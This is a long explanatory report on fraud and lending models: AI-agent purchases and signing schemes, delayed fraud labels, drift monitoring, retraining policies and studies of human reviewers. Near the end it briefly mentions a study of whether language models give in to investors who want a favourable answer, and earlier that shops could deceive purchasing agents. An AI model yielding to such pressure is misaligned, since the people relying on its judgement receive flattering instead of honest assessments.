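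The British figures give some reason for caution about the most dramatic deepfake cases. FinCEN's alert cites a press report of an employee who paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. In the UK, losses to criminals posing as chief executives halved in 2025, and losses to those posing as police or bank staff fell to their lowest since at least 2020. Deepfakes may have made individual attempts more convincing while warnings and payment checks stopped more of them. The growth was in investment and purchase scams, where easily produced, personalised text and fake endorsements could matter more than imitating a particular person. UK Finance does not measure AI's contribution to that growth.

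### Honest customers who look like bots

With purchases by AI agents, the likely error is that a fraud model flags a legitimate purchase. Criminals have long used automated programs to test stolen cards, so models learned to treat unusual speed, uniform patterns and connections from data centres as signs of fraud. Purchases made by an honest customer's AI agent can have all of these features.

Suppose a payment company handles 1,000,000 purchases, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and blocks every purchase that looks automated. At first, it blocks 50 frauds and 1,000 honest purchases. After customers start using AI agents, the number of honest purchases it blocks rises to 50,000.

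| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds blocked | 50 | 50 |
| Honest purchases blocked | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Fraud among automated purchases | 4.8% | 0.1% |

The mix of inputs has changed, and so has the risk of one of them. An automated purchase is now no more likely to be fraud than any other, but the company blocks fifty times as many honest ones. This change is easier to see than the new scam in the earlier example, because the number of blocked purchases rises sharply. It is harder to tell whether an attack or a popular new shopping program caused the rise, because a blocked purchase rarely gets a label.

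Card networks have responded by giving agents a way to identify themselves. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an approved agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a published key. The signature expires quickly and works only for that shop, so a criminal who copies it cannot use it elsewhere. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and issues them tokens to use in place of the card number. The network can link these tokens to a particular agent and to the customer's consent.

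If 45,000 of the 50,000 honest agent purchases in the example carried a valid signature and none of the frauds did, the company could block only unsigned automated purchases. It would turn away 5,000 honest purchases instead of 50,000. The benefit depends on how many agents and shops join the signing scheme, and on criminals not using approved agents.

A valid signature identifies the agent, but a fraudulent shop could still deceive that agent into buying something worthless. Such a purchase would resemble an authorised scam in that every credential would be valid, but the shop would have deceived a program instead of a person. If the customer then disputes the purchase, the bank has to decide whether to label it as fraud, the agent's mistake or a purchase the customer regrets. UK Finance's 2025 figures have no separate category for agent purchases, so they do not show how often these scams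 or disputes happen.

### Models trained on whole payment histories

Older fraud models usually score a payment using facts about it and a few summaries of past activity, such as the number of purchases that day. Some payment companies now train larger neural networks on long sequences of payments, much as developers train language models on sequences of words. The network can learn common patterns from unlabelled payments, so developers need labels only to connect those patterns with fraud. In principle, this makes better use of payments whose outcomes developers learn late or never.

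Mastercard said in February 2024 that, in early modelling, a system that takes into account which shops a cardholder is likely to visit raised fraud detection by 20% on average and by as much as 300% in some cases. Without the starting rates, those percentages do not show how much fraud the system still misses. In another type of fraud, card testing, criminals make many small purchases to find out which stolen cards work. The payment processor Stripe said in May 2025 that a model trained on tens of billions of payments had raised its detection of card-testing attacks on large merchants from 59% to 97%.

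Card testing is a familiar type of fraud, and it produces bursts of similar payments that a model of sequences should be good at detecting. Neither company claimed to have tested its model on a type of fraud absent from the training data. To run such a test, a bank could remove every investment scam from its training records, including those mislabelled as genuine, and then measure how many the model catches at a fixed number of false alarms. Ordinary tests on later payments don't show whether a model can catch new types of fraud if the same types appear in both the training and test periods. The closure of a dark market was closer to such a test for the Bitcoin models described earlier, and they performed badly.

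A larger model also cannot detect a difference that is not in its inputs. Suppose 1,000 customers each send £4,000 to a new investment firm, and 20 of them are victims of a scam. If nothing in their payment histories distinguishes the 20, the best possible model gives all 1,000 the same 2% risk. To do better, the bank needs information from outside the payment history. UK Finance describes two such sources: a list of registered investment firms, and a service called Scam Signal, through which mobile networks warn banks in real time. Payments made before these sources existed lack this data, so a model cannot learn how much weight to give it until newer payments have been labelled.

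## 2025 and 2026: noticing that a model is failing before the losses are known

Until most labels arrive, a bank can judge its fraud model only by the inputs, the model's scores and a few early complaints. Recent research tries to detect a failing model from these, but inputs and scores can't reveal every failure.

Suppose a bank handles a million payments in a day, including 10,000 medium-sized transfers to new payees. In version A of that day, 10 of these transfers are scams, and in version B, 260 are. Everything the bank records about the payments is the same in both versions, so the model gives them the same scores, and any test computed from inputs and scores has the same result. A test that raises an alarm in version B therefore also raises one in version A, where nothing is wrong. If the test involves chance, it is as likely to raise a false alarm in version A as it is to catch the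 failure in version B.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* includes an experiment of this kind on 590,540 online card payments. Relabelling most of the frauds as genuine without changing the inputs triggered none of the monitors, as the argument implies. The monitors reacted every time the experiment combined changed labels with random noise in the inputs. But they would have reacted to the noise alone, so that result is no evidence that they can detect a change in fraud.

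The limit is strict only when the inputs match exactly. A real scam usually leaves a trace, such as many payments to the same few accounts. A method that does not wait for full labels therefore needs an assumption about how a failure would show up in the data it has.

| What the bank watches | Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs or scores | Harmful changes move them, and harmless ones mostly don't | A scam looks ordinary, or December shopping looks strange |
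| The model's own confidence | Its probabilities are still calibrated | The model is confident that a new scam is safe |
| Disagreement between models | They make different mistakes | Both learned from the same old data |
| A second model that predicts errors | New errors resemble old ones | The fraud is of a new kind |
| Complaints and staff overrides | They change because the model has changed | The bank has new staff or a new policy |
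| The first labels to arrive | They are typical of the rest | Victims of a new scam take longer to notice |

The second method adds up the model's probabilities to estimate how much fraud it has caught and missed. This estimate is least reliable when the model is failing to recognize fraud, which is when the bank most needs it. In the earlier example of a new scam, the model gave most of the scam payments low scores. Those payments would add almost nothing to the estimate of missed fraud, so estimated recall would stay close to 80% while actual recall fell to 62.5%.

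### Tests on the inputs

Financial firms most often measure changes in inputs with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides an input into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin before and after:

PSI = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose half of all payments used to be under £50, and now 60% are. The population stability index (PSI) is 0.10 × ln(0.60/0.50) + (−0.10) × ln(0.40/0.50), or 0.018 + 0.022, which is about 0.04. By a common rule of thumb, only a value above 0.2 is a significant shift. The share of payments under £50 would have to rise to about 72% to reach that threshold. *Evidence Sufficiency* points out that the threshold has no theoretical basis and no known error rate.

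The index is also insensitive to changes in small groups. If one kind of payment grows tenfold, from 0.1% of the total to 1%, the PSI is only 0.02. The new scam in the earlier example made up 250 payments in a million, and its effect on the index would be thousands of times too small to reach the threshold.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares old and new data without using bins. It finds the share of cases below each possible value in both sets and takes the largest gap between them, which in this example is at least 10 percentage points. It can detect a move from £10 payments to £49 payments, which a single "under £50" bin hides. It also gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed.

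With large samples, that p-value triggers alarms over very small changes. At a significance level of 0.001, two samples of 1,000 payments must differ by about 8.7 percentage points to trigger an alarm, but two samples of a million need to differ by only 0.28 points. Customers' habits change by that much all the time. The alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but not whether the model still works.

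In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran the KS test on the same 590,540 card payments and found that 190 of 428 inputs had shifted between the first and second half of the data. At the significance level used, chance alone would flag fewer than one input. Yet the fraud model showed no consistent loss of performance, so a bank that retrained whenever inputs shifted would have retrained unnecessarily.

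### A second model that predicts the first one's errors

Researchers at Mastercard took a different approach. Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, describe a system called PRODEM for fraud labels that arrive one to six months late. They tested it on two private datasets, each covering nine months at a large card issuer. One had over three million card payments a month, with fraud in 0.42% of those approved. The other had about five million accounts, 0.91% of them affected by fraud. The procedure was the same for both:

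1. The researchers trained a fraud model of 150 decision trees on months 1 and 2 and then left it unchanged.
2. They compared its decisions in month 3 with the labels, and trained a larger neural network on the same inputs to imitate the model's scores and to predict which of its decisions were wrong.
3. In months 4 to 9 they ran both models without labels. If the network predicted an error on a flagged payment, they counted a false alarm. If it predicted an error on an unflagged one, they counted a missed fraud.

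PRODEM raises an alert when the estimated share of fraud caught, by value, falls below 75% of its starting level, or when estimated false alarms rise by more than 25%. The second model can be larger than the first because it doesn't have to run while a customer is waiting.

About two thirds of the errors PRODEM predicted were real, and it found about two thirds of all errors. The best alternative, which treats uncertain scores as likely errors, reached about half on each measure. In both datasets, PRODEM raised its alert in the fourth of the six test months, one month before the best alternative. The next table compares its estimates with the changes between the first and last test month that Sethi and colleagues measured from the labels.

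| | Card payments: actual | Card payments: estimated | Accounts: actual | Accounts: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud value caught | −55.6% | −34.1% | −32.4% | −51.3% |
| False alarms | +201% | +170% | +173% | +144% |

PRODEM's estimates got the direction of change right every time. Their size was much less reliable for missed fraud, where the estimate was too mild in one dataset and too severe in the other. The estimates for false alarms were closer, but a bank may not need a second model to notice those. If false alarms triple, the total number of alerts also rises sharply, and the bank can count alerts the same day. The paper did not compare PRODEM with a simple alert count.

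The one-month lead is also hard to interpret. With three million payments a month, a KS test at the chosen significance level should detect a gap of about 0.13 percentage points, yet it raised no alarm until month 6. The comparison presumably used smaller samples or required several inputs to shift, and that choice would largely determine when the alarm came. Both fraud models deteriorated, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often PRODEM would raise an alert for a model that was still sound.

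A bank would face a further delay that the experiment leaves out. The second model learns from the labels for month 3, and if labels take up to six months to arrive, the last of them arrive in month 9, when the test ends. The bank could train on the labels that arrive early, but then the second model would learn mainly about errors that are discovered quickly.

### When the second model meets something new

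PRODEM's second model receives the same inputs as the first, so the example of the two identical days also applies to it. If a new scam looks like ordinary payments and month 3 contained no cases of it, the second model has no basis for predicting an error. It can detect when familiar kinds of error become more common, or when more payments resemble those the first model used to handle badly. This ability probably explains its success here, and it is useful because many failures are of this kind.

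*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses a similar second model to predict the first model's errors. It argues that the second model might be more reliable than the first because it only has to identify the groups of cases that the first predicts poorly, which can be easier than predicting the outcome itself. The method also uses labelled data to set the threshold that separates small errors from large ones. But a threshold set on old errors can't be relied on for a group that the first model used to predict well and now gets wrong.

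Sethi and colleagues do not report testing whether the second model could detect the first model's failures on a type of fraud left out of both models' training data.

### Fourteen detectors on seven datasets

A larger group of methods, called drift detectors, watches a stream of cases and raises an alarm when something changes. Most track the model's error rate and so need labels. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 detectors on seven public, non-financial datasets, including electricity prices, forest types and gas-sensor readings.

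In real data, nobody knows exactly when a change happened, so the researchers shuffled each dataset to remove any existing changes and inserted one at a random point. They did this 50 times for each dataset and type of change. A detection counted only if it came within a set number of cases of the end of the change, ranging from 500 to 2,500 depending on the dataset. The table gives average recall for sudden changes.

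| Detector | What it watches | Input columns scrambled | High values of one input removed | One class relabelled | One class made rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Errors | 93% | 29% | 58% | 36% |
| STEPD | Errors | 92% | 36% | 58% | 39% |
| ADWIN | Errors | 55% | 40% | 47% | 51% |
| GMA | Errors | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| STUDD | A second model's imitation of the first | 75% | 48% | 41% | 38% |
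| ABCD(X) | Inputs only | 96% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

GMA detected nearly every change, but over nine in ten of its alarms were false, so it is not useful in practice. SEED and STEPD had the best overall balance, but for gradual changes only 9% to 33% of SEED's alarms were correct, depending on the type of change.

ABCD(X) detected almost every case of scrambled columns and none of the relabelled classes, as expected of a method that uses only inputs. More surprisingly, it detected only 1% of the changes in the second column, where the researchers had removed every case above the median of one input. A particular test can therefore miss a change that is in principle visible in the inputs.

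STUDD's 41% for relabelled classes is consistent with the logical limit, even though the inputs had not changed. Some of those detections were probably false alarms that happened to fall inside the window. STUDD also received information from the labels indirectly, because the classifier learned from each new label immediately, which changed its predictions and made it harder to imitate. A bank's model stays fixed between retrainings, so STUDD would not get that information from it.

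Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark gave detectors every label immediately. If a bank's labels take 120 days to arrive, a detector that tracks errors starts 120 days late. Fraud is also much rarer than the classes in these datasets. At a base rate of 0.1%, a window of 2,500 payments contains two or three frauds, too few to show that recall has fallen. Dasari tried ADWIN, which compares recent and earlier error rates, on the card payments described above. In 51 of 54 configurations, it used all its allowed retrainings on false alarms in the first half of the data.

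### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

A bank that suspects its model is out of date usually retrains it. The simplest policy is to retrain on a fixed schedule. The alternative is to retrain only when an alarm goes off, which should save effort when little changes and speed up the response when a lot changes.

Dasari compared retraining on a schedule with retraining triggered by alarms in 3,933 runs on artificial data and on data about network attacks and LendingClub loans. Each run allowed only 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and the old model kept working while its replacement was being prepared. With models that stayed fixed between retrainings, the schedule did better after both sudden and gradual changes. On the artificial data, its accuracy was 8.6 percentage points higher after sudden changes and 9.8 to 16 points higher after gradual ones. When a simple error threshold was used as the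 alarm, noise triggered most of the retrainings before the change came. The drift detector ADWIN often failed to react to gradual change. Alarms did better only when conditions alternated between two states.

When the model also learned from each new case as it arrived, the choice of policy made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons. Learning this way requires immediate labels, and the banks in the ECB's workshops did not let their models learn while in use. The experiments used a simple linear model, so the differences between policies may not be the same size for the decision trees that banks prefer.

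Yelleti (2025), in *ROSFD*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about alarms than Dasari does. On streams of fraud data, training only when a detector raised an alarm greatly reduced the number of retrainings, with little loss in ranking. The results are compatible because Yelleti examines how many retrainings a firm can skip, not how best to use a fixed number, as Dasari does. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) replaces fixed rules with a program that learns from experience when to retrain. When labels were delayed, the program outperformed the usual rules, including a schedule with the same number of retrainings.

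When loan data shift, a bank can often do something cheaper than retrain its model. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested a rule for choosing the response on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. The rule leaves the model alone if the inputs have hardly changed, recalibrates it after a moderate shift if predicted default rates no longer match actual ones, and retrains it only after a severe shift. Compared with retraining every year, the rule cut costs by about 73%, with a modest loss in the model's ability to rank loans by risk.

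The saving depends on retraining costing five times as much as recalibration, which is an assumption. Rahman and Tabassum also chose their thresholds after seeing all nine test years. They assume that each year's outcomes are available before the next year's decisions, although a loan made in December has had no time to default by January. They measure success by how little the model's performance varies from year to year, so a model that was equally bad every year would score perfectly. The sequence of responses is sensible, but the 73% is probably too optimistic for a lender that has to set the thresholds in advance.

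### Fresh data or complete labels

Any retraining policy also has to settle how recent the training data should be. Last week's payments reflect current fraud but have few labels, while payments from four months ago have nearly all their labels but may be out of date. Dhama (2026), in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, another paper from Mastercard, expresses this trade-off as a formula. With the values Dhama gives for a typical card network, and a method that corrects for missing labels, it is roughly

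error = 0.031 / (share of labels that have arrived) + 0.001 × (days waited)

Half of the labels arrive within 23 days. Solving the formula exactly gives a wait of about 31 days, or 10 days if fraud changes ten times as fast. Both waits are much shorter than the 77 to 120 days that Dhama estimates for a network that uses its labels without correction. Dhama concludes that the network should wait two weeks at most, and not at all if fraud changes ten times as fast, but this conclusion is mistaken because it relies on an approximation that does not hold for these values. With no wait there are no labels, so the first term of the formula becomes infinite.

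Another solution is to use an early sign of the outcome as a temporary label. Sarig, Guy and colleagues did this at Meta in *Mind the Gap* (2025), where models predict which users will fail to pay for services or will have their payments reversed. The final outcome takes weeks or months to be known, so the researchers based temporary labels on what happened soon after each transaction. These labels contain more errors than the final ones, but they let the model learn from more recent behaviour. In a test on live users, the change produced a statistically significant increase in revenue net of losses from non-payment.

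Suppose that 100 of 1,000 customers will never pay. After a week, 80 customers have had a failed charge: 60 who will never pay and 20 who will pay later. If a failed charge is used as a stand-in label for non-payment, a quarter of those labels are wrong, and they miss 40 real cases. These labels may still be better than perfect labels from three months ago if behaviour changes quickly. But people who learn to pay the first bill and default on the second would be labelled "paid". The method assumes that the early sign keeps its relationship to the final outcome, so a firm has to check this against the final labels as they arrive.

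A revenue gain in live use is stronger evidence than most research in this area offers, because it accounts for any money lost through errors in the labels. But this gain comes from one company's non-payment models, and victims of an authorised scam may give no early sign.

### Forgetting old fraud

Retraining on recent data alone can make a model worse. Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning*, studied about 6.5 million cases from the French banking group BPCE. Each time a customer added a new payee, a model estimated the probability that the account would receive a fraudulent transfer within 30 days. This happened in fewer than one in a thousand cases.

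Over eight months of 2022, a model trained once on three months of data did better on average than one retrained every month on only the latest month. Retraining monthly on the latest three months worked best, raising average precision by up to 22% compared with using one month. In March, however, that model did worse than the one that was never retrained, which suggests that an older kind of fraud had returned.

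Forgetting is only part of the explanation. One month had about 540,000 cases, so it had at most a few hundred frauds. A model trained on three times as many examples should do better even if fraud never changes, and Amekoe and colleagues emphasise the shortage of examples. To separate the two causes, they would have to compare training on one month with training on three months that together contain the same number of frauds.

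*Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems* (2025) describes the same danger in models for money laundering, which can lose the ability to detect a tactic that is missing from the latest data. According to the review, few studies have tried to measure such forgetting in fraud detection. A bank can take the simple precaution of keeping a permanent set of old frauds and testing every new model on it before deployment. It can then see which old frauds the new model no longer detects, although it still has to decide whether they are likely to return.

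### Learning from the model's own decisions

Old fraud can also disappear from the training data because the model is good at stopping it. In an example from Dhama, there are 10,000 frauds. The network declines 4,000, and nobody confirms whether those payments were fraudulent. Nobody reports another 2,000, and 1,500 labels arrive too late for training. Of the remaining 2,500 labels, about 200 are wrong. The new model therefore learns from about 2,300 correctly labelled frauds, mostly of the kinds that the old model missed and that customers report quickly.

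Suppose 1,000 payments a month share a suspicious pattern and half of them are fraud. The model blocks 480 of the frauds and 300 honest payments. Of the 220 payments it approves, 20 turn out to be fraud.

| Training data | Payments of this kind | Labelled as fraud | Apparent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What really happened | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Approved payments only | 220 | 20 | 9% |
| Blocked payments counted as fraud | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

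A model retrained only on approved payments learns that the pattern is fairly safe. If it lets all 1,000 payments through, the bank suffers 500 frauds instead of 20, and once the labels arrive, the next model learns to block the pattern again. Counting every blocked payment as fraud avoids that cycle, but it also labels the 300 wrongly blocked payments as fraud, so the retrained model rates similar customers as even riskier. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' fast labels are less prone to this error because investigators phone the cardholders.

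Dhama's correction estimates the missing labels from similar payments that the network approved, and gives more weight to approved payments of a kind that the network usually declines. This works only if the network sometimes approves such payments. In one example, Dhama estimates an 89% probability that a declined payment was fraud, and treats the network's low approval rate for such payments as a sign of high risk. But that rate reflects the old model's risk scores, so using it as evidence can repeat the old model's mistakes.

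To get independent evidence, the bank could approve a random 1% of the payments it would otherwise block. In the example, that is about eight payments a month. After a year, the bank would have about 94 labels, enough to establish that roughly 60% of the payments it blocks are fraudulent. To get them, it would have let through about 58 frauds that its model had caught.

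## 2020 to 2026: experiments on what human reviewers add

Random checks of approved payments are too slow to give reviewers early warning of a new scam. In the earlier example, 1,000 checks would find about 0.2 cases on average.

Reviewers have a better chance of spotting the scam among the alerts. The model flags only 25 of the 250 scam payments, but it raises just 5,620 alerts in all, so 1,000 alerts contain four or five scam payments on average. If ten reviewers share the work, each sees two or three cases among about 560 alerts and may well take them for oddities. Reviewers therefore learn about a new scam mainly from the few cases the model flags and from customer complaints, and they are more likely to recognise it if they discuss their cases with each other.

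Reviewers who depend this much on a model may still improve its decisions on the cases it refers to them. Researchers have tested this with fraud analysts and lenders.

### Fraud analysts with scores and explanations

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three professional fraud analysts accept or decline real payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model had given all of these payments inconclusive scores. The analysts first saw only the payment details, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation of the score as well. The explanations came from three common methods, SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter. Each listed the six inputs that had contributed most to the score and whether they had raised or lowered it.

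*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. The researchers cut the share of fraudulent payments from half to 15%, as in the analysts' normal work, and let the analysts pass doubtful payments to a senior colleague. They also added two kinds of sham explanation. One listed inputs chosen at random, and the other listed irrelevant facts such as the last two digits of an internet address.

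| What the analysts saw | First test: accuracy | First test: seconds per payment | Follow-up: accuracy | Follow-up: revenue lost | Follow-up: seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62% | 60 | 77% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Details, score and real explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 | 81–83% | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 |
| Details, score and random explanation | | | 83% | 9.0% | 56 |
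| Details, score and irrelevant explanation | | | 81% | 9.7% | 62 |

In the first test, the score made the analysts faster, but their accuracy dropped to no better than a coin toss, though the drop was significant only at the 10% level. Blind trust in the score is an unlikely reason, because analysts who all followed the same score should have agreed more often. Instead, agreement fell from 77% to 63% on the payments that all three reviewed, although there were only about 25 of these in each condition. The test's artificial fraud rate probably hurt accuracy more. Half the payments were fraudulent, but the analysts approved more than three quarters of all payments. They seem to have assumed the fraud rate from their usual work, much as a model's scores reflect the fraud rate in its training data.

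The follow-up is the better guide to the analysts' real work. Its main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. It counted a missed fraud at three times the payment's value and a wrongly blocked payment at 0.8 times. By this measure, approving every payment would have lost about 13%, if frauds and honest payments were of similar value. The analysts therefore did better than no review, with or without the score. None of the conditions let the model decide alone, so the test does not show whether the analysts also did better than the model.

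The score had no significant effect on lost revenue but saved 28 seconds per payment. Referrals to senior colleagues fell from 5.9% of payments to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds because Amarasinghe and colleagues counted each referral as ten extra minutes. Fewer referrals save time in ordinary times, but when fraud is changing, a bank may want its analysts to refer more payments that puzzle them.

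Real explanations slowed the analysts down again and did not measurably improve their decisions, and sham explanations did about as well. Yet the analysts reported being certain of 27% to 36% of their decisions with real explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone and 12% with only the payment details. They caught about 39% of the fraud with real explanations and 49% with the score alone, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the difference may be due to chance. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could explain some of the gain in speed.

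Language models can now also investigate alerts. *FAA Framework* describes a system that gathers and weighs the evidence on a suspicious card payment, and tests it on the borderline cases where a fraud model is least confident. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) reports the result in its title, and also examines whether the models give in to investors who want a favourable answer. But comparing models with people does not measure how well a reviewer would do with a model's help. The analysts' false confidence is a reason to test that separately, since a fluent written case for blocking a payment could be more persuasive than a list of six inputs.

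### Lenders who could adjust the model

The largest experiment on human discretion was in trade credit, where suppliers let business customers pay later. Costello, Down and Mehta ran it with Credit2B, a company that pools suppliers' payment records, and reported it in *Machine + Man* (2019). Credit2B's neural network scores each customer and recommends a credit limit. On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of 428 lenders received a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit to reflect what they knew about the customer. The other half saw only the recommendation.

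Lenders with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations, but their total lending did not change detectably. Over the next two months, the share of their loans that fell overdue dropped by 13% more than in the control group. The improvement came almost entirely from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model had little information. For public companies and private ones that used social media, the model did as well without the lenders' adjustments.

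Where several lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider ended up with worse payers. They also had a much larger increase in sales orders, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. A model trained only to predict late payment cannot weigh that risk against the extra sales. But if lenders can overrule a risk estimate for commercial reasons, the bank needs to be able to tell those overrides from the ones based on a different view of the risk.

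Lenders in the control group could also depart from the recommendation, though less easily, so the experiment did not compare people with a machine. Credit2B did not record the slider positions, so Costello and colleagues inferred the slider's use from the loans. They had not registered their subgroup analyses in advance, and Costello sat on the company's advisory board. *Technology is changing lending*, a published response, points out that lenders concentrated their adjustments on newer customers, about whom they should have the least private knowledge. The slider may have worked partly by making lenders reconsider those accounts, which would still be useful but would not require private knowledge.

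Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese small-business lender where loan officers made the lending decisions until 2020 and an AI system made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the AI system has recommended a decision and terms, and a loan officer has made the final decision after meeting the applicant online for about half an hour. The researchers compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with the estimated profit on the AI's terms.

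On average the officers added profit, and they added more when their notes contained information that is hard to put in a database, such as whether relatives would support the borrower. They added less when they came from the borrower's home town, when they lagged behind colleagues in the number of loans approved, and at the busiest hours of the day. In July 2024 the lender began explicitly judging officers on the quality of their loans as well. This reduced the harm from personal ties and sales pressure, but tiredness and distrust of the AI did more harm than before. The profit on the AI's terms is hypothetical, and the comparison leaves out applicants whom the officers rejected.

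People did worse when they made the whole decision themselves. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams's randomised experiment in car lending, algorithmic decisions led to 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human ones. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones.

People may add most when they have information that the model lacks, which would explain these results. The Chinese officers talked to applicants, and some of Credit2B's lenders knew their customers, while the fraud analysts saw much the same data as the model. Phoning the cardholder, as in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' system, probably adds more to a fraud decision than reviewing the same data again.

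### People and models in the pandemic

None of these experiments included a planned shift in conditions, so they provide little evidence on whether reviewers help when a model is out of date. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) comes closest to testing this, using data on American car loans from before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Loans were not randomly assigned to human or automated review, but some lenders automated many more decisions just above certain credit scores than just below them, and borrowers on either side of such a threshold were otherwise alike.

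Suppose a lender automates 40% of loans just below a threshold and 70% just above it, and the default rate just above it is 0.6 percentage points higher than expected from the borrowers' scores. If automation is the only reason, automating 30 more loans in every 100 caused 0.6 more defaults, so automating a loan raises its probability of default by 0.6 / 0.30, or 2 percentage points. Khoei estimated and compared this effect before and after the pandemic began.

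Before the pandemic, automated and human decisions did not differ significantly. Afterwards, automated loans defaulted more often. The thresholds were at fairly high credit scores, so Khoei also compared whole lenders. Lenders that automated all decisions did worse than those that used both methods, mainly on borrowers with low incomes, low scores or large loans relative to the car's value.

Khoei attributes the difference to human judgement, for example in anticipating layoffs in badly affected industries. The clearest evidence is that the loans people approved became smaller and shorter than the automated ones, and covered less of the car's price. A manager could have achieved some of this with an overlay on the automated system, such as a lower maximum loan. People may therefore have done better partly because a lender can give its staff new instructions quickly, while a changed model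 needs testing first. Interest rates on the automated loans also rose relative to those on the loans people approved, which could have caused some defaults. A lower default rate does not show that the caution was profitable, since a lender can always reduce defaults by lending less.

Lenders that used both methods sent only modestly more applications to people during the pandemic. Their underwriters had little spare time, and hiring was slow. A bank that plans to fall back on human review when its model fails therefore needs spare reviewers beforehand.

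### Deciding which cases people should see

A bank with limited staff has to choose which cases its reviewers see. The simplest rule is to refer the cases where the model's confidence is lowest, but a reviewer may find those just as hard. A method called learning to defer also estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about a case, and gives the case to the reviewer or model with the best chance.

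If one reviewer were better at everything, that rule would give them every case. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), Alves, Leitão and colleagues therefore assign a whole batch of cases at once. For example, if there are two alerts and each reviewer has time for only one, the best reviewer can't take both. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company.

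| Chance of a correct decision | Alert 1 | Alert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior reviewer | 95% | 90% |
| Junior reviewer | 90% | 60% |
| Model | 80% | 55% |

The senior reviewer is best at both. If she takes alert 1, where she is most likely to be right, and the junior takes alert 2, the expected number of correct decisions is 0.95 + 0.60, or 1.55. If they swap, it is 0.90 + 0.90, or 1.80. The system searches for the assignment with the highest total:

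maximise the sum, over all cases, of P(correct | case, decision-maker)

Each case goes to exactly one decision-maker, and nobody gets more cases than they can handle. (The published formula has "minimise", evidently a misprint.) In training, the researchers give more weight to cases where a mistake would be expensive. In their main setting, a missed fraud costs about 17.5 times as much as a wrongly rejected customer.

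The new deferral method was tested on artificial bank-account applications modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A first model raised alerts, and the system divided these equally among a second model and nine simulated analysts. In the main setting with fewer alerts, the loss per 100 alerts, measured in missed frauds, was 4.58 when the second model decided everything, 4.0 with random assignment, 3.63 with an older deferral method and 3.4 with the new one. Across six settings, the new method reduced losses by 8.4% on average, apparently compared with the older method. It was clearly better in five settings, and the result in the sixth was inconclusive.

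These results offer evidence on how to divide work, but they don't show how good human analysts are, because Alves and colleagues designed the simulated analysts to do better on average than rejecting every alert. In the settings where a wrong rejection cost least, the system was worse than chance at predicting which analyst decisions would be right. Feedzai has also released *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud dataset for testing such methods in 300 scenarios, but simulated reviewers are still much easier to obtain than real ones.

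A real bank would find it harder to learn how good its reviewers are. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the bank often doesn't find out whether the purchases they decline were fraudulent. Reviewers who get the hardest cases will also seem to make more mistakes. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every reviewer some randomly chosen cases, to compare reviewers fairly and to detect changes in how they decide.

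Those changes matter because most of these methods assume that a reviewer's reliability is fixed. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou and Wynn (2026) use each person's recent results to predict when their reliability will change, for instance through fatigue. This led to better decisions about who should get each case in tests on images, medical diagnosis and hate speech. It would be harder to do with fraud, where labels arrive late. If such a system assigns only cases that have already raised an alert, as in Feedzai's test, it cannot help with the 375 frauds in the earlier example.

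### When explanations help, and when they mislead

Explanations have helped people more in lending than in the fraud tests. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main reasons for an algorithm's recommendation. Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that these evaluators did not overrule the algorithm much more often, but chose better when to do so. They were most useful when the stated reasons seemed to contradict each other, and they reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found that evaluators at an Asian microloan company improved most when they had both explanations and a lot of information about the borrower.

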